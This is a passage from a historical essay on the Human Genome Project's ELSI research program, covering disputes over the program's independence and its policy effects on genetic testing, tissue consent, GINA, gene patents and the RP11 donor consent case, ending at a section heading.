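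He had two main arguments for this. First, no single body makes genetics policy. Doctors set standards of care, universities set rules for research, and legislatures write laws, so no single way of delivering advice would suit them all. The program had used a panel of senior experts to reach doctors, a short report to reach the White House, and the press to embarrass companies. Second, a commission depends on the politicians who create it. Juengst listed several federal ethics bodies that had recently failed, including the congressional board that broke up over abortion. Grantees, he argued, could speak freely and would stay with a subject as long as they had funding.

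His best example was research on families with inherited diseases, which was not among the nine topics. Scientists and patients raised it at an ELSI conference in February 1991. To find a disease gene, researchers need blood samples and medical histories from many relatives, and the federal rules on human subjects did not specify how to treat a whole family. At a second meeting, in June 1992, researchers discovered that they had each come up with their own, conflicting answers. Some altered family trees before publication to hide people's identities. They disagreed about whether to recruit people through a relative or approach them directly, and about whether volunteers were entitled to see uncertain early results.

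Participants at the second meeting asked for guidance from the NIH office that interprets the federal rules, beginning a series of events that nobody at NIH had planned. The office and the genome center brought geneticists and ELSI grantees together that October, and within about a year the office had added a chapter to its handbook for institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. An alliance of some 200 patient organizations turned the chapter into a list of questions for families to ask researchers. Medical journal editors then condemned the practice of disguising family trees, largely for reasons that the ELSI-funded philosopher Madison Powers had worked out.

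### What the record to 1995 supports

Neither Juengst nor Hanna was neutral. Juengst had run the program, and Hanna was writing for an Institute of Medicine committee on how the country should handle such questions. Juengst observed that almost everyone who made the same complaint as Hanna wanted a new national ethics body. Hanna's evidence seems to stop in the middle of 1993, when many projects were unfinished. The committee that published her chapter was kinder to the program than she was, and recommended that other parts of NIH fund similar research.

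In April 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, to protect people whose genes put them at risk of a disability. The commission refused, on the grounds that a risk is not yet a disability. Grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department kept arguing for the protection, and in March 1995 the commission changed its position. Hanna, who used the request as one of her examples, praised the attempt but recorded only the refusal.

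This case and the handbook chapter show that the program could influence policy, so the strongest form of the criticism is wrong. But in both cases an agency already had the authority to act, as NIH's gene therapy committee had in the 1980s. The program had much less success where a legislature had to act. By the end of 1995, Congress had passed no law on genetic discrimination in insurance, and Maryland legislators were still discussing a model genetic privacy law that the Energy Department had commissioned.

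A commission would probably not have done better on insurance. The main recommendations depended on universal health coverage, which Congress would not pass even though President Clinton had made it his chief domestic cause. The failure of his reform is therefore poor evidence for Hanna's view.

The way the insurance report was produced is better evidence for it. Juengst counted the report among the un-commission's successes, and it did rely on work by grantees. But the task force itself was much like a small commission. Somebody had to choose the members, persuade insurers and patient groups to meet for two years, and get them to agree on one set of recommendations. The working group also made the request to the employment commission, which no grantee had a duty to do. The agencies had promised Congress policy options, and on that promise the record favors Hanna. Research grants produced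 knowledge and people who could use it, but the program made public proposals mainly when someone organized those people into a body that could speak for them. Juengst's un-commission worked best on the conduct of research, where the experts were talking to colleagues who could change their own practice.

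## 1990 to 1997: the dispute over independence

Hanna and Juengst disagreed about whether the ELSI program could influence policy. Other critics had a more basic complaint, that people funded by the genome project could not judge it freely. The complaint covered both the researchers who took grants and the working group that advised the NIH genome center. The working group fell out with the center's director in 1996 and no longer existed by the end of 1997, but the grants continued.

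### Buying off the critics

The harshest charge was that the ethics money was an attempt "to buy off the very critics who might otherwise make trouble," as Juengst put it, citing *Exploding the Gene Myth* (1993) by the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the writer Elijah Wald. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen trace the image of a fox guarding the chicken coop to the same book.

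Money might have this effect without anyone intending it. A scholar who hopes for another grant may soften any criticism of the people who award it, or may stay outspoken but move to a safer subject, such as how insurers use a genetic test rather than whether anyone should develop it. There was some evidence of a shift to safer subjects. Juengst conceded that the working group's early policy priorities all lay "downstream" of the genome project. They involved changes by insurers, employers and doctors, but would have required very little of genome scientists.

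The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group with roots in the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s, announced that it shared the program's concerns but would not ask NIH for funding, so that its views would stay independent. Jonathan Beckwith, the skeptical molecular biologist whom Watson had wanted on the working group, told Juengst about this in February 1990. Beckwith himself joined the group and later helped lead the insurance task force. Both choices were reasonable, but if the most suspicious people stay away from a program, it has fewer critics, and the charge that it lacks independence becomes more accurate.

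Juengst accepted that gratitude, intimidation or worry about future funding might affect what grantees concluded. He replied that people who fail to get a grant, or refuse on principle to apply, have biases of their own, such as disappointment, suspicion and pride. The only check he could suggest was to look for systematic differences between the conclusions of funded and unfunded scholars. He didn't report such a comparison, so his reply shows only that the charge of bias is hard to prove or disprove.

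Juengst's better argument was that peer-reviewed grants put university researchers as far from government influence as anyone could get while still taking public money. He also named grantees who had used that freedom. Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science, first studied whether the genome project would harm small laboratories, then wrote about how the project set its priorities, including those of the ELSI program. Dorothy Nelkin analyzed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. Sahotra Sarkar used the project as the main case in a philosophical study of the limits of explaining disease through genes. After one review meeting, a geneticist remarked that this was the only federal science program he had seen that funded its own critics.

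These were real criticisms, but they were scholarly works that threatened nobody's budget. Juengst's best example of criticism with more serious consequences was the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan by population geneticists to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a workshop in March 1993, Bill Schneider, a historian with ELSI funding, correctly predicted that the plan would provoke political opposition in poorer countries. NIH and the Department of Energy both held back from supporting it. Juengst presented this as federal science using ethics research to restrain itself, but the agencies were declining somebody else's proposal, which is much easier than slowing down their own project.

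NIH broke the rules of the grant system at least once, when it canceled a grant for a conference on crime that reviewers had already approved. The cancellation caused a national controversy, and NIH then reinstated the grant. Juengst took the uproar as a sign that the system usually protected researchers well. That seems fair, but he also described pressure that outsiders would not have noticed. The program's staff increasingly had to defend studies of the history, philosophy and culture of genetics at length, even after the studies had passed peer review. Juengst disliked the program's direction under Francis Collins, which may have influenced his account. Still, he had run the program until 1994, and the center's director had the final say on grants. Peer review protected individual scholars from punishment for their conclusions better than it protected whole types of research that the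 center's leaders thought impractical.

### The question nobody paid for

Another criticism was that the program left out the question of whether the genome project should go ahead at all. Annas and Elias called this "perhaps the most important" policy issue but accepted that the project should not pay to study it. According to Boyer and McEwen, Hubbard and Wald pointed to the same gap but took it as evidence against the program.

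Juengst sided with Annas and Elias. In his view, the program existed to tell conscientious genome scientists what they needed to know to do their work responsibly, a purpose that assumes the work is worth doing.

All three were right that the project was the wrong funder for a study of whether it deserved priority. Few doubters would have believed an NIH grantee who concluded that the genome project deserved its budget. Congress was better placed to decide. It had its own study from the Office of Technology Assessment and held annual budget hearings, where Representative Obey had already suggested a delay.

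But if the question of whether the project should exist was outside the program's scope, supporters could not offer the program as proof that the project had passed an independent test. Critics also wondered how objective grantees could be on narrower issues when their funder assumed that genome research was a good to be protected. Juengst answered that anyone who studied the history and assumptions of applied genetics would inevitably examine the genome project's own values. Hilgartner's work shows that this could happen, but it was not inevitable, since a study of cystic fibrosis counseling could easily be excellent without raising the matter.

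### Advisers at the director's pleasure

The third form of the charge concerned how the working group was set up, not anyone's state of mind. As Hanna had pointed out, the center's director could dismiss the group's members at any time. They were supposed to give the director frank advice about the project the director ran, but they had no fixed terms to protect them if they did.

Watson's choice of Beckwith doesn't refute the charge that the group lacked independence, because its independence would then depend on which advisers Watson preferred, and his successor could prefer different ones.

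Collins seemed at first to want a stronger group. He added members from the public, the clinical professions and genome science. He paid for the group's two new staff positions from the budget for the center's own laboratories, although some people had proposed taking the money from ELSI grants. Juengst gave him credit for this. It was generous, but it also made the group's staff dependent on money the director controlled.

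A year later, under a new mission statement, the two agencies' advisory councils gave the group responsibility to "explore and propose" policy options. It now had much of the work of a national commission but none of the legal protection. Juengst objected that the change would raise expectations the group could not meet. He did not predict a fight over who controlled it, but both problems arose because the members had reason to think they were speaking to the country, while the director could reasonably think of them as his advisers.

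### The break in 1996

Lori Andrews became chair in 1995, when Nancy Wexler's five-year term ended. By then the group had moved into behavioral genetics, the study of how genes influence traits such as intelligence and aggression. It had written a statement on *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that linked inherited differences in intelligence to social class and, more tentatively, to race. According to NHGRI's *National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research Summary of Meeting* (1996), Troy Duster, a sociologist and the group's vice chair, told the center's advisory council in early February 1996 that the group had sent it to 19 journals and other publications. *Science* had printed part of the statement as a letter.

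The group also planned an anthology on behavioral genetics, which Collins vetoed early in 1996. Dolan and colleagues don't give a reason for the veto. Andrews resigned that February, and they report that she accused the center of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. She later wrote that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member, although the group had neither nominated nor voted for that person.

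Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions. The *Bell Curve* statement gives him some support, since it shows that the group published a position on a very heated subject. The complaint about stacking is also plausible, because some genome scientists had been lobbying for more scientists in the group. The director could choose members without the group's consent, so Collins probably had the power to do what Andrews objected to. Her complaint was as much about that arrangement as about Collins.

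The anthology and the crime conference both dealt with human behavior, a part of genetics with an ugly political history, and officials intervened in both. The conference's grant had passed peer review, and NIH eventually reinstated it. The working group had no similar procedure to rely on, so its chair could either accept the veto or leave.

Duster took over as acting chair and called for the group to become independent of the center. He also argued that the set-aside was too small and suggested a 50:50 split. Because genetic tests were getting further and further ahead of treatments, he said, it was "particularly absurd" to give 95 percent to mapping and sequencing and 5 percent to the social consequences.

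This was a good provocation but, like Watson's 3 percent, it was not based on an estimate of need. The ELSI program could have used more money. In fiscal 1995 it funded only 16.4 percent of applications, according to NHGRI's *Summary of Meeting* for May 1996. But funding every application, good or bad, at the same average cost would have taken roughly 30 percent of the genome budget, well short of half. A larger share would not have settled the dispute with Collins either, because the group would still have had to ask him for permission to publish an anthology.

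Duster's demand for autonomy was therefore the more important one, and Collins rejected it, saying the group needed "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission." He described the group's legal position correctly, but he also conceded what critics had been saying since the early 1990s, that the advisers were not independent.

### The evaluation

On April 30, 1996, Collins and Ari Patrinos, who ran the Energy Department's health and environmental research, appointed a committee to evaluate the working group. Andrews suspected that the committee's real purpose was to investigate her resignation. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. Elke Jordan, Collins's deputy, told the advisory council in May that the evaluation had been under discussion before Andrews left. Jordan was not a neutral witness, but the group's role had been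 in dispute for years, so her account is believable.

The evaluators had ties to the agencies involved. Anne Spence, a geneticist and one of the two chairs, sat on the genome center's own council, and the Energy Department's advisory committee chose the other chair, the law professor Mark Rothstein. But the two chairs picked the other nine members, according to the council's minutes, and those nine included Hilgartner, one of Juengst's examples of a critical grantee. NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, which the committee finished in December 1996, also recorded "serious concerns" about the working group's lack of resources and independence, its conflicts with the center's own policy staff, and the staff's failure to share essential information. The committee heard strong disagreement about whether the staff had told the group enough about the grants, but declined to decide who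 was right.

Their main finding was that the working group's job was impossible and that it was in the wrong place to do it. It was supposed to advise on research grants and also make policy on medical records, health insurance and employment, from inside agencies whose mission was to map and sequence DNA. For example, the task force on genetic testing, which the group had set up in 1995, was technically a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council at NIH, with a similar position at the Energy Department. It needed the cooperation of federal regulators and professional societies with far more power.

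The committee recommended splitting up the work:

1. A research evaluation committee of at most 12 experts would replace the working group and advise the two genome programs on their ELSI grants.
2. The NIH director would consider a process to coordinate ethics work on genetics across all the institutes.
3. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would set up an Advisory Committee on Genetics and Public Policy, with 15 to 18 members, its own budget and staff, and the power to form task forces.

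The evaluators wanted the grants to stay inside the genome project, where researchers would be in contact with the science. They wanted policy work to move up to the Secretary's office, which they considered the most independent place available within government. They admitted that a "totally independent critique" of federal research might not be possible anywhere inside the government.

In February 1997 Duster gave the advisory council a document in which the working group's executive committee supported the recommendations. According to NHGRI's *Summary of Meeting* for that month, he said the new committees should start from scratch and that the working group's members were ready to resign. Duster, who also sat on the council, seconded the motion to endorse the plan, and it passed unanimously. The remaining members of the working group then resigned, and the group ended that year.

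### Removal or transfer

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these events without choosing between them. In the first, Collins and Patrinos used the evaluation to get rid of a group that could set its own agenda. In the second, the evaluation moved policy work to committees better placed to do it.

The timing favors the first reading. The chair resigned over interference, the official she had accused helped appoint a committee to examine her group, and the group was then dissolved. But the committee's reasoning does not look like a pretext. The House Committee on Government Operations had asked for a separate policy body in 1992, and Hanna had identified much the same weakness in the program in 1995, before the dispute over the anthology. Duster's support is the strongest evidence for the second reading. He had publicly demanded autonomy and had no obvious reason to help Collins cover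 up a purge. Presumably he thought a committee in the Secretary's office would be freer than the one he was leading.

The transfer reading therefore better describes what people thought they were agreeing to. Whether the transfer took place is less clear, and depends on what the new committees were allowed to do and how long they lasted.

### What became of the committees

The two agencies quickly acted on the first recommendation, establishing the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group in July 1997 with the ethicist LeRoy Walters as chair. The group reviewed the grants and helped write the ELSI goals in the genome project's plan for 1998 to 2003. In its final report, in early 2000, it found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses among the grants, which Juengst had said were getting harder to fund. It also noted that some scientists remained "indifferent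 or even hostile" to ELSI research. The group asked for a new joint planning group to succeed it, but the agencies did not create one.

The NIH genome center set up the ELSI Research Advisors in the fall of 2000 as a subcommittee of its own advisory council. Their 2003 paper stated that the center had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies." ELSI researchers would build knowledge, and the center's policy office, which was part of the director's office, would pass their findings on to policymakers. The advisors' 2005 *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* repeated the House committee's 1992 point that a grant program inside the government could not effectively present policy recommendations to Congress. Another internal group, the Genomics and Society Working Group, replaced the advisors in 2012 and was still advising the council a decade later.

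The NIH director acted on the second recommendation in July 1997 by creating a coordinating committee for all of NIH. According to NHGRI's *The ELSI Working Group*, the committee covered subjects well beyond genetics, including transplants from animals to humans and research on people with cognitive impairments. It let institutes share information but could not replace public advisers.

The third recommendation mattered most for independence, and it took the longest. The department chartered a Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing in June 1998, 18 months after the evaluation. The evaluators had proposed a broader committee, on genetics and public policy in general. The committee was also closer to NIH than its title suggests. The transcript of its fourth meeting lists an NIH official as executive secretary and Collins as NIH's alternate representative (Secretary's Advisory Committee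 on Genetic Testing, 2000). Including Collins made sense, because he knew the subject and ran a major program in it. But he was one agency's representative among several, and could not veto the committee's publications as he had the working group's anthology.

In 2002 the department replaced this committee with the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society, whose broader remit was close to what the evaluators had asked for. But Brickley, in *US genetic policy panel forms*, reported complaints that the Bush administration was filling scientific panels with conservatives. The new committee's members included a Republican health lobbyist and a founder of a group that opposed embryonic stem cell research. Moving policy work to the Secretary's office had made it more independent of the genome center but more exposed to party politics, much as Juengst had warned about commissions.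 The committee still did substantial work, and its report on gene patents became part of the evidence in a Supreme Court case. It ended in 2011, and Dolan and colleagues name no successor.

They also list the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which ran from 1996 to 2001, among the bodies that took over the working group's policy functions. This is doubtful, because the commission already existed in May 1996, when the evaluation had barely started. It also dealt with all of bioethics, so it could take up genetics only when it had time. In early 1997, for example, after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, President Clinton gave it 90 days to report on cloning, according to NHGRI's *Summary of Meeting* for May 1997.

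For about 13 years, the department had a committee that could do some of the working group's policy work from a stronger position, so it is hard to describe the evaluation as simply a way to silence advisers. But the transfer was late and partial, and it did not last. The ELSI program's remaining advisers worked inside the institute and mostly advised it on grants. Dolan and colleagues conclude that few of the successor bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities. The long-term result was close to what Andrews had feared, whatever Collins intended in 1996.

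The grants lasted because the law required them. Since 1993 Congress has required NIH to spend at least 5 percent of the genome center's budget on "reviewing and funding proposals" about ethical and legal issues. The set-aside was $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). A director irritated by the grantees could not spend that money on sequencing instead. But the requirement applied only to proposals. The two agencies funded the working group's activities from their administrative budgets, so Collins could stop the anthology, and the agencies could later end the group, without reducing the set-aside.

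## 1991 to 2026: what the research changed

### What the grants produced

After the working group ended in 1997, the ELSI program's influence depended mainly on its grants. LeRoy Walters's review group assessed the program's first decade in NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000). NIH had supported more than 190 projects and the Department of Energy more than 95. These projects had led to about 625 articles, books, broadcasts, websites, museum exhibits and school courses.

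About 30 percent of the projects were for education. One team sent free teaching materials to more than 30,000 biology teachers, and another taught basic genetics to more than 1,200 judges. But none of the education projects had adequately tested whether its audience learned anything, so the reviewers could say only that awareness seemed to have risen.

NIH had counted more than 480 projects by 2014, according to Benowitz's *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment*, and more than 600 by 2025. The program also trained scholars, spending about $4 million, or 18 percent of its budget, on this in 2020. Dolan and colleagues write that before the program there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies. The reviewers of 2000 considered the new community of researchers a clear sign of success. The community is an asset, but any funder that pays for research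 on a subject for ten years will end up with people who study it. It is harder to determine whether anyone outside that community acted on its work.

In 2004 the genome center began funding larger teams, the Centers of Excellence in ELSI Research, partly to connect findings more closely to policy. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, trace the idea to a prominent genome scientist at a planning meeting in 1998. Each center was to bring ethicists, lawyers and social scientists together with geneticists, turn research into usable policy options, and train new scholars.

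The first four full centers were at Duke, Stanford, Case Western and the University of Washington. Their subjects included patents and data sharing, the genetics of behavior, genetic enhancement, and care for people with poor access to medicine. Three smaller exploratory centers started at the same time. Each full center cost $0.7 million to $0.95 million in its first year.

The centers were expensive for a program with $18.5 million a year. In 2005, the ELSI Research Advisors projected that they could take more than half of the ELSI budget by 2008, and warned that little was left for new proposals from individual scholars. The shortage doesn't seem to have lasted. By 2020, 68 percent of the program's money went to research that investigators had proposed themselves, and NIH was still funding three centers.

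### What the reviewers found missing

The reviewers of 2000 thought the NIH grants had become too clinical. Two large calls for applications, on tests for cystic fibrosis and for inherited cancer risk, had drawn many good researchers and shifted the whole program toward those topics. Several teams could say how to counsel a patient about a cystic fibrosis test, but hardly anyone had asked whether the law should give more protection to a worker whose risk of illness is genetic than to one whose risk comes from being born poor.

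Few of the lead researchers were economists, anthropologists or moral philosophers, and very few belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, even on projects about minority groups. The reviewers also found that researchers had largely overlooked how commercial interests affected genetic tests, a subject the program had dropped from its priorities nine years earlier.

The reviewers partly blamed the application form. A philosopher working alone had to complete the same long form, with the same detailed budget, as a large clinical team. The reviewers suspected this discouraged some scholars and led others to pad their proposals. They recommended grants of under $50,000 a year with a much shorter application.

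The genome center introduced such grants, but they never made up more than 4.6 percent of ELSI spending between 2001 and 2004. The imbalance remained in 2004, when about $7.6 million went to research on genetic risk information in health care and about $74,000 to research on the ethical limits of genetics.

Dolan and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap. The genome center wants doctors to adopt genetic medicine and needs many thousands of people for its studies, so it may give lower priority to research that doesn't serve those ends. They offer this as a possibility, but it fits the pattern better than the form does, since the imbalance lasted longer than the shorter form did. It also suggests that the funder influenced which questions got money more than what grantees concluded.

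NIH staff have since carried out a new review of all 35 years of grants. According to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), they sorted the projects by topic, population studied and approach, and discussed the results with their advisers in September 2025. The review should show which gaps remain, but not what the research changed, which requires tracing particular studies to particular decisions.

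### Tests for cystic fibrosis and cancer

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestion. People with one faulty copy of the gene are healthy carriers, but each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease. Scientists found the gene in 1989, and doctors then had to decide whether to offer a carrier test to millions of healthy people.

In 1991 the ELSI program called for studies of this question and funded seven across the country. Its staff brought the teams together regularly to compare methods and avoid duplicating work. In April 1997 the researchers presented their data to an independent panel at an NIH consensus conference. The panel recommended offering the test to couples planning a pregnancy or seeking prenatal testing, and to people with affected relatives, but not to the general population. A society of obstetricians and a society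 of medical geneticists then worked with the genome center on guidelines for doctors.

Boyer and McEwen call this the first time ELSI research directly informed clinical policy. The link is strong, because the panel had the studies and the guidelines followed from its advice. The studies probably affected how doctors offered the test more than whether they offered it. Once the gene was known, laboratories could sell a test, and the medical societies would have needed a policy on it.

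The findings also had an unusual advantage because the genome center both paid for the studies and helped write the guidelines. They didn't depend on an official coming across a journal article. Hanna had complained in 1995 that the program had no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. In this case its staff had built one, although it took six years to get from the call for applications to the conference.

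The program used the same method for cancer. In 1994 it called for studies of how to test for genes that raise the risk of breast, ovarian and colon cancer, because it expected scientists to find several. It began with 15 teams and later added five. In 1997 members of the group published recommendations in JAMA, a leading medical journal, on what patients should know before a test and on follow-up care for people who carry a risky variant.

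The reviewers of 2000 wrote that such guidance would "almost certainly not have occurred," or would have been less careful, without this group. The claim that it would have been less careful is easier to believe, because companies were starting to sell the tests and doctors with worried patients would have wanted guidance from somebody. By 2005 other publications had cited the group's articles more than 750 times, according to the ELSI Research Advisors. The citations show that researchers knew the articles, but not that doctors followed them. Boyer and McEwen report that the recommendations strongly influenced later clinical guidelines, which is better evidence, though both helped run the program.

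### Consent for research on stored tissue

Hospitals and laboratories keep huge collections of blood and tissue left over from surgery, diagnosis and earlier studies. Researchers could traditionally use a sample without asking the patient, provided no name was attached. In the early 1990s ELSI researchers began to question this practice, because a DNA sample can reveal disease risks for both the patient and their relatives.

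An Energy Department grant funded Philip Reilly's study of how DNA banks handled privacy. Another grant funded a survey by Robert Weir's group at the University of Iowa of the consent forms that researchers were using. In 1994 the ELSI program and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a workshop for ELSI scholars, geneticists and pathologists, who look after most of the stored tissue. Boyer and McEwen describe the discussions as "sometimes explosive."

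Under the resulting recommendations, published in JAMA in December 1995, researchers who wanted to reuse a stored sample would need new consent from the donor or a formal waiver. Many scientists objected that this would take time and money and slow research that could save lives. In *Dangerous Intersections* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1996), David Korn argued against stricter protections and stressed how valuable stored samples are to medicine.

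The objection was reasonable, especially for old collections whose donors were dead or hard to find. But a later ELSI-funded study found that most donors would let researchers reuse their samples and only wanted to be asked. Researchers now usually ask permission for future studies when they first take a sample, which is much cheaper than finding the donor again.

Boyer and McEwen write that the recommendations "were eventually adopted," which is true of much ordinary practice, but federal rules did not go as far. In 2015 regulators proposed requiring consent for research on nearly all stored samples, with or without names, but dropped the idea in 2017. NIH's 2014 policy on sharing genomic data is closer to the workshop's recommendations.

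The program deserves a good deal of credit for this change. Its grantees raised the question and gathered the first evidence, and the JAMA article set the framework for later policy, according to an annotated reading list at the Online Ethics Center. Technology also contributed to the change. Researchers learned to identify people by combining unnamed DNA data with public records, and police began finding suspects through their relatives' entries in ancestry databases. These developments made the workshop's worry seem much more plausible than it had in 1995.

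### The law against genetic discrimination

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) is the best-known result people attribute to the program. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and employers from using it in decisions such as hiring and firing.

Genetic discrimination was among the program's first subjects. In 1992 Paul Billings and colleagues, funded by the Energy Department, published an article reporting the accounts of people who believed that insurers or employers had treated them unfairly because of their genes. It became one of the most cited ELSI papers. In 1995 the working group and its breast cancer partners published recommendations on health insurance. A 1996 law then stopped group health plans from treating a genetic test result as an existing illness in someone who was not sick, and in 2000 President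 Clinton barred genetic discrimination against federal employees.

A general law took much longer. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill in 1995. The Senate passed versions with no opposing votes in 2003 and 2005, but business groups opposed them and the House did not vote on either. By the time GINA passed, many others had worked for it, including patient groups and Francis Collins. They also had an example in Burlington Northern Santa Fe, a railroad company that federal officials sued in 2001 for secretly running genetic tests on workers with wrist injuries.

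Boyer and McEwen say that ELSI research provided a foundation for GINA, and Dolan and colleagues list the law among the program's concrete results. "Foundation" seems about right, because the research helped define the problem and supplied early proposals. But it cannot explain why Congress acted in 2008 rather than 1998.

The program also had little evidence that such discrimination was common. The reviewers of 2000 noted criticism of the Billings study's methods and thought it might be cited so often partly because other data were lacking. Mark Hall, another grantee, found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using genetic tests on healthy people, whether or not a state had banned the practice. *Harm, hype and evidence* (Caulfield, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2013) concluded that much policy on genetic discrimination, genetic testing and patents seemed to rest more on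 anecdote and speculation about harm than on the available evidence.

The law's supporters reasonably answered that few insurers had any results to misuse because few healthy people had taken genetic tests, and that fear alone could keep patients away from useful tests and from research. In their view, Congress was right to act before the harm became common. But this argument depends on patients' fear, which researchers and officials may have increased by repeatedly warning about discrimination.

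GINA also has large gaps. It doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, where insurers have a stronger reason to care about a customer's risk of Huntington's or Alzheimer's disease. It exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers. It also protects people from discrimination based on their genes, but not on an illness they already have. In 1993 the program's own insurance task force had warned against separating the two. The Affordable Care Act closed this last gap for most health insurance in 2014, when it stopped insurers from turning sick people away or charging them more.

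### Gene patents

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years (Park, Cook-Deegan and Rai, 2025, *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics*). Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The patents let it stop other laboratories from offering tests for these variants.

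NIH listed patents among its nine research topics in 1990, and Congress mentioned them in the 1993 law. The program funded some early studies, and the Energy Department supported the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg's work on who should own genetic discoveries. But according to Boyer and McEwen, the program had no major influence on patent policy until it had a team that understood the science, the law and the economics. The Duke center, which Robert Cook-Deegan started in 2004, provided that team.

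The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society commissioned case studies of how patents and licenses affected access to tests for conditions including cystic fibrosis and hearing loss. It used the studies in its report on gene patents, which became part of the evidence in the case against Myriad. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that nobody can patent a natural stretch of DNA just for isolating it. DNA copied in the laboratory without the parts that cells edit out could still qualify for a patent.

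The research's effect on the ruling is less clear. The justices had to decide whether isolated DNA is a product of nature, and the answer doesn't depend on whether patents make tests scarce or expensive. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation organized the lawsuit, and in 2010 the Justice Department told the courts that isolated human DNA should not be patentable. Baldwin and Cook-Deegan (2013) noted that lower courts had struck down Myriad's broad claims on methods of comparing genes before the Supreme Court ruled.

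The studies found mixed evidence on whether gene patents had held back testing. Cook-Deegan, a leading researcher in the program's best-documented legal case, and his coauthors complained in their 2013 article that policy on patents, among other subjects, ran ahead of the evidence. Still, the program made sure that a federal committee had careful studies to read, which it could not have done when the patent dispute broke out at NIH in the early 1990s.

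### The project's own donor

McEwen told Benowitz that the program had its greatest influence on how scientists conduct genomic research. The Human Genome Project's choice of DNA donors is a hard test of that claim, because in that case the program was advising its own funders.

The project's scientists had always expected the first human sequence to combine DNA from many people. Boyer and McEwen recall that in 1995 it became clear that most of it would come from one person. The scientists weren't very worried at first, since nobody had attached a name to the sample. ELSI researchers pointed out that if the name ever came out, the donor and their relatives could face discrimination, and that one person's DNA was an odd choice for a sequence meant to represent humanity.

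The early samples had other problems. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation published with STAT, drew on more than 100 emails, letters and other documents from the genome center's archive. It reports that project members learned in the spring of 1996 that laboratories had prepared several of the DNA collections without informed consent or review by an ethics board. One collection apparently came from the body of a teenager whose relatives had donated it for scientific use but had not agreed to this project.

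In August 1996 Collins and Ari Patrinos of the Energy Department issued guidance for the sequencing laboratories. According to Human Genome News' *DOE, NCHGR Issue Human Subject Guidelines* (1996), the guidance called for multiple donors, free and informed consent, privacy, and review board approval before work began. Boyer and McEwen say this was the first time the program's ethics expertise contributed directly to the daily work of the project's scientists. They add that the guidance looked especially wise once a private company was criticized for basing its sequence on one well-known scientist.

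The public project's sequence also came mostly from one person. In March 1997 Pieter de Jong, who prepared DNA for the project at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, advertised for 20 volunteers. The consent form stated that "we expect that no more than 10%" of the final sequence would come from any one donor. De Jong picked two samples at random, and his laboratory first processed the one from a man now known only as RP11. RP11's DNA made up just over 74 percent of the draft sequence published in 2001.

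Collins saw the problem in time, writing to colleagues in September 1998 that the consent form's wording made him uneasy. He noted that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid using more, and asked, "how far can we push this?" The laboratory had kept no record of which man gave which sample, so asking RP11 for new consent would have meant asking all ten male volunteers and hoping that none refused.

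In October, Collins told the chair of Roswell Park's review board on a conference call that a 10 percent limit would devastate the project's momentum, according to another participant's notes. Days later the board voted unanimously against trying to contact the men. It reasoned that an expectation was not a guarantee, that a search might expose RP11's identity, and that delaying the genome would be unethical because so many patients stood to benefit.

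Collins told Undark that he had not pressured the board and that the main reasons for relying on one donor were technical, because it is harder to assemble an accurate sequence from several people's DNA. But Robert Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centers, thought time was the bigger factor. Craig Venter had founded a rival company in May 1998 and promised a human genome by 2001, and RP11's DNA was ready when other new samples weren't. "We were panicking," said Patrinos, adding that this was a reason but no excuse.

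The published paper also gave readers the wrong impression by describing the donors as anonymous volunteers chosen by a kind of lottery. Six of the eight named DNA collections had caused concern in 1996, and four of those six came from de Jong.

RP11 has probably not been harmed. It is hard to identify someone from a DNA sequence without a matching sample, and with one it would be easy whether he had contributed 7 percent or 70. But the law professor Hank Greely told Undark that the 10 percent limit was a substantial part of the form's promise of confidentiality, and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum thought a reasonable person would have read it as a real limit. They are right that the limit mattered. The 1995 recommendations on stored tissue had called for either new consent or a formal waiver, and the board's vote came close to a waiver. But the board acted after a call from the head of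 the agency paying for the work, whose deadline was at stake in the decision.

The program had identified this risk and contributed its expertise to written guidance. When following the plan would have meant losing time in a race, Collins, his staff and a hospital's review board decided among themselves what to do. The working group had ended the year before. Its members might not have changed the outcome, but they would have had a reason to object, and Lori Andrews had already shown that a chair might object publicly.

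ELSI researchers had more success with the International HapMap Project, which began soon afterward and cataloged common genetic differences in several populations. They helped plan it from the start. At their insistence, researchers consulted each community before collecting samples. They also influenced which groups took part and how scientists would label them. This slowed the work and annoyed some geneticists, but Boyer and McEwen believe it also spared the project the accusations of exploitation that had hurt the earlier Human Genome Diversity Project. The geneticists had a strong interest in avoiding the same trouble, so in this case the ethical advice also served the project's own interests.

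### Speculation and exceptionalism

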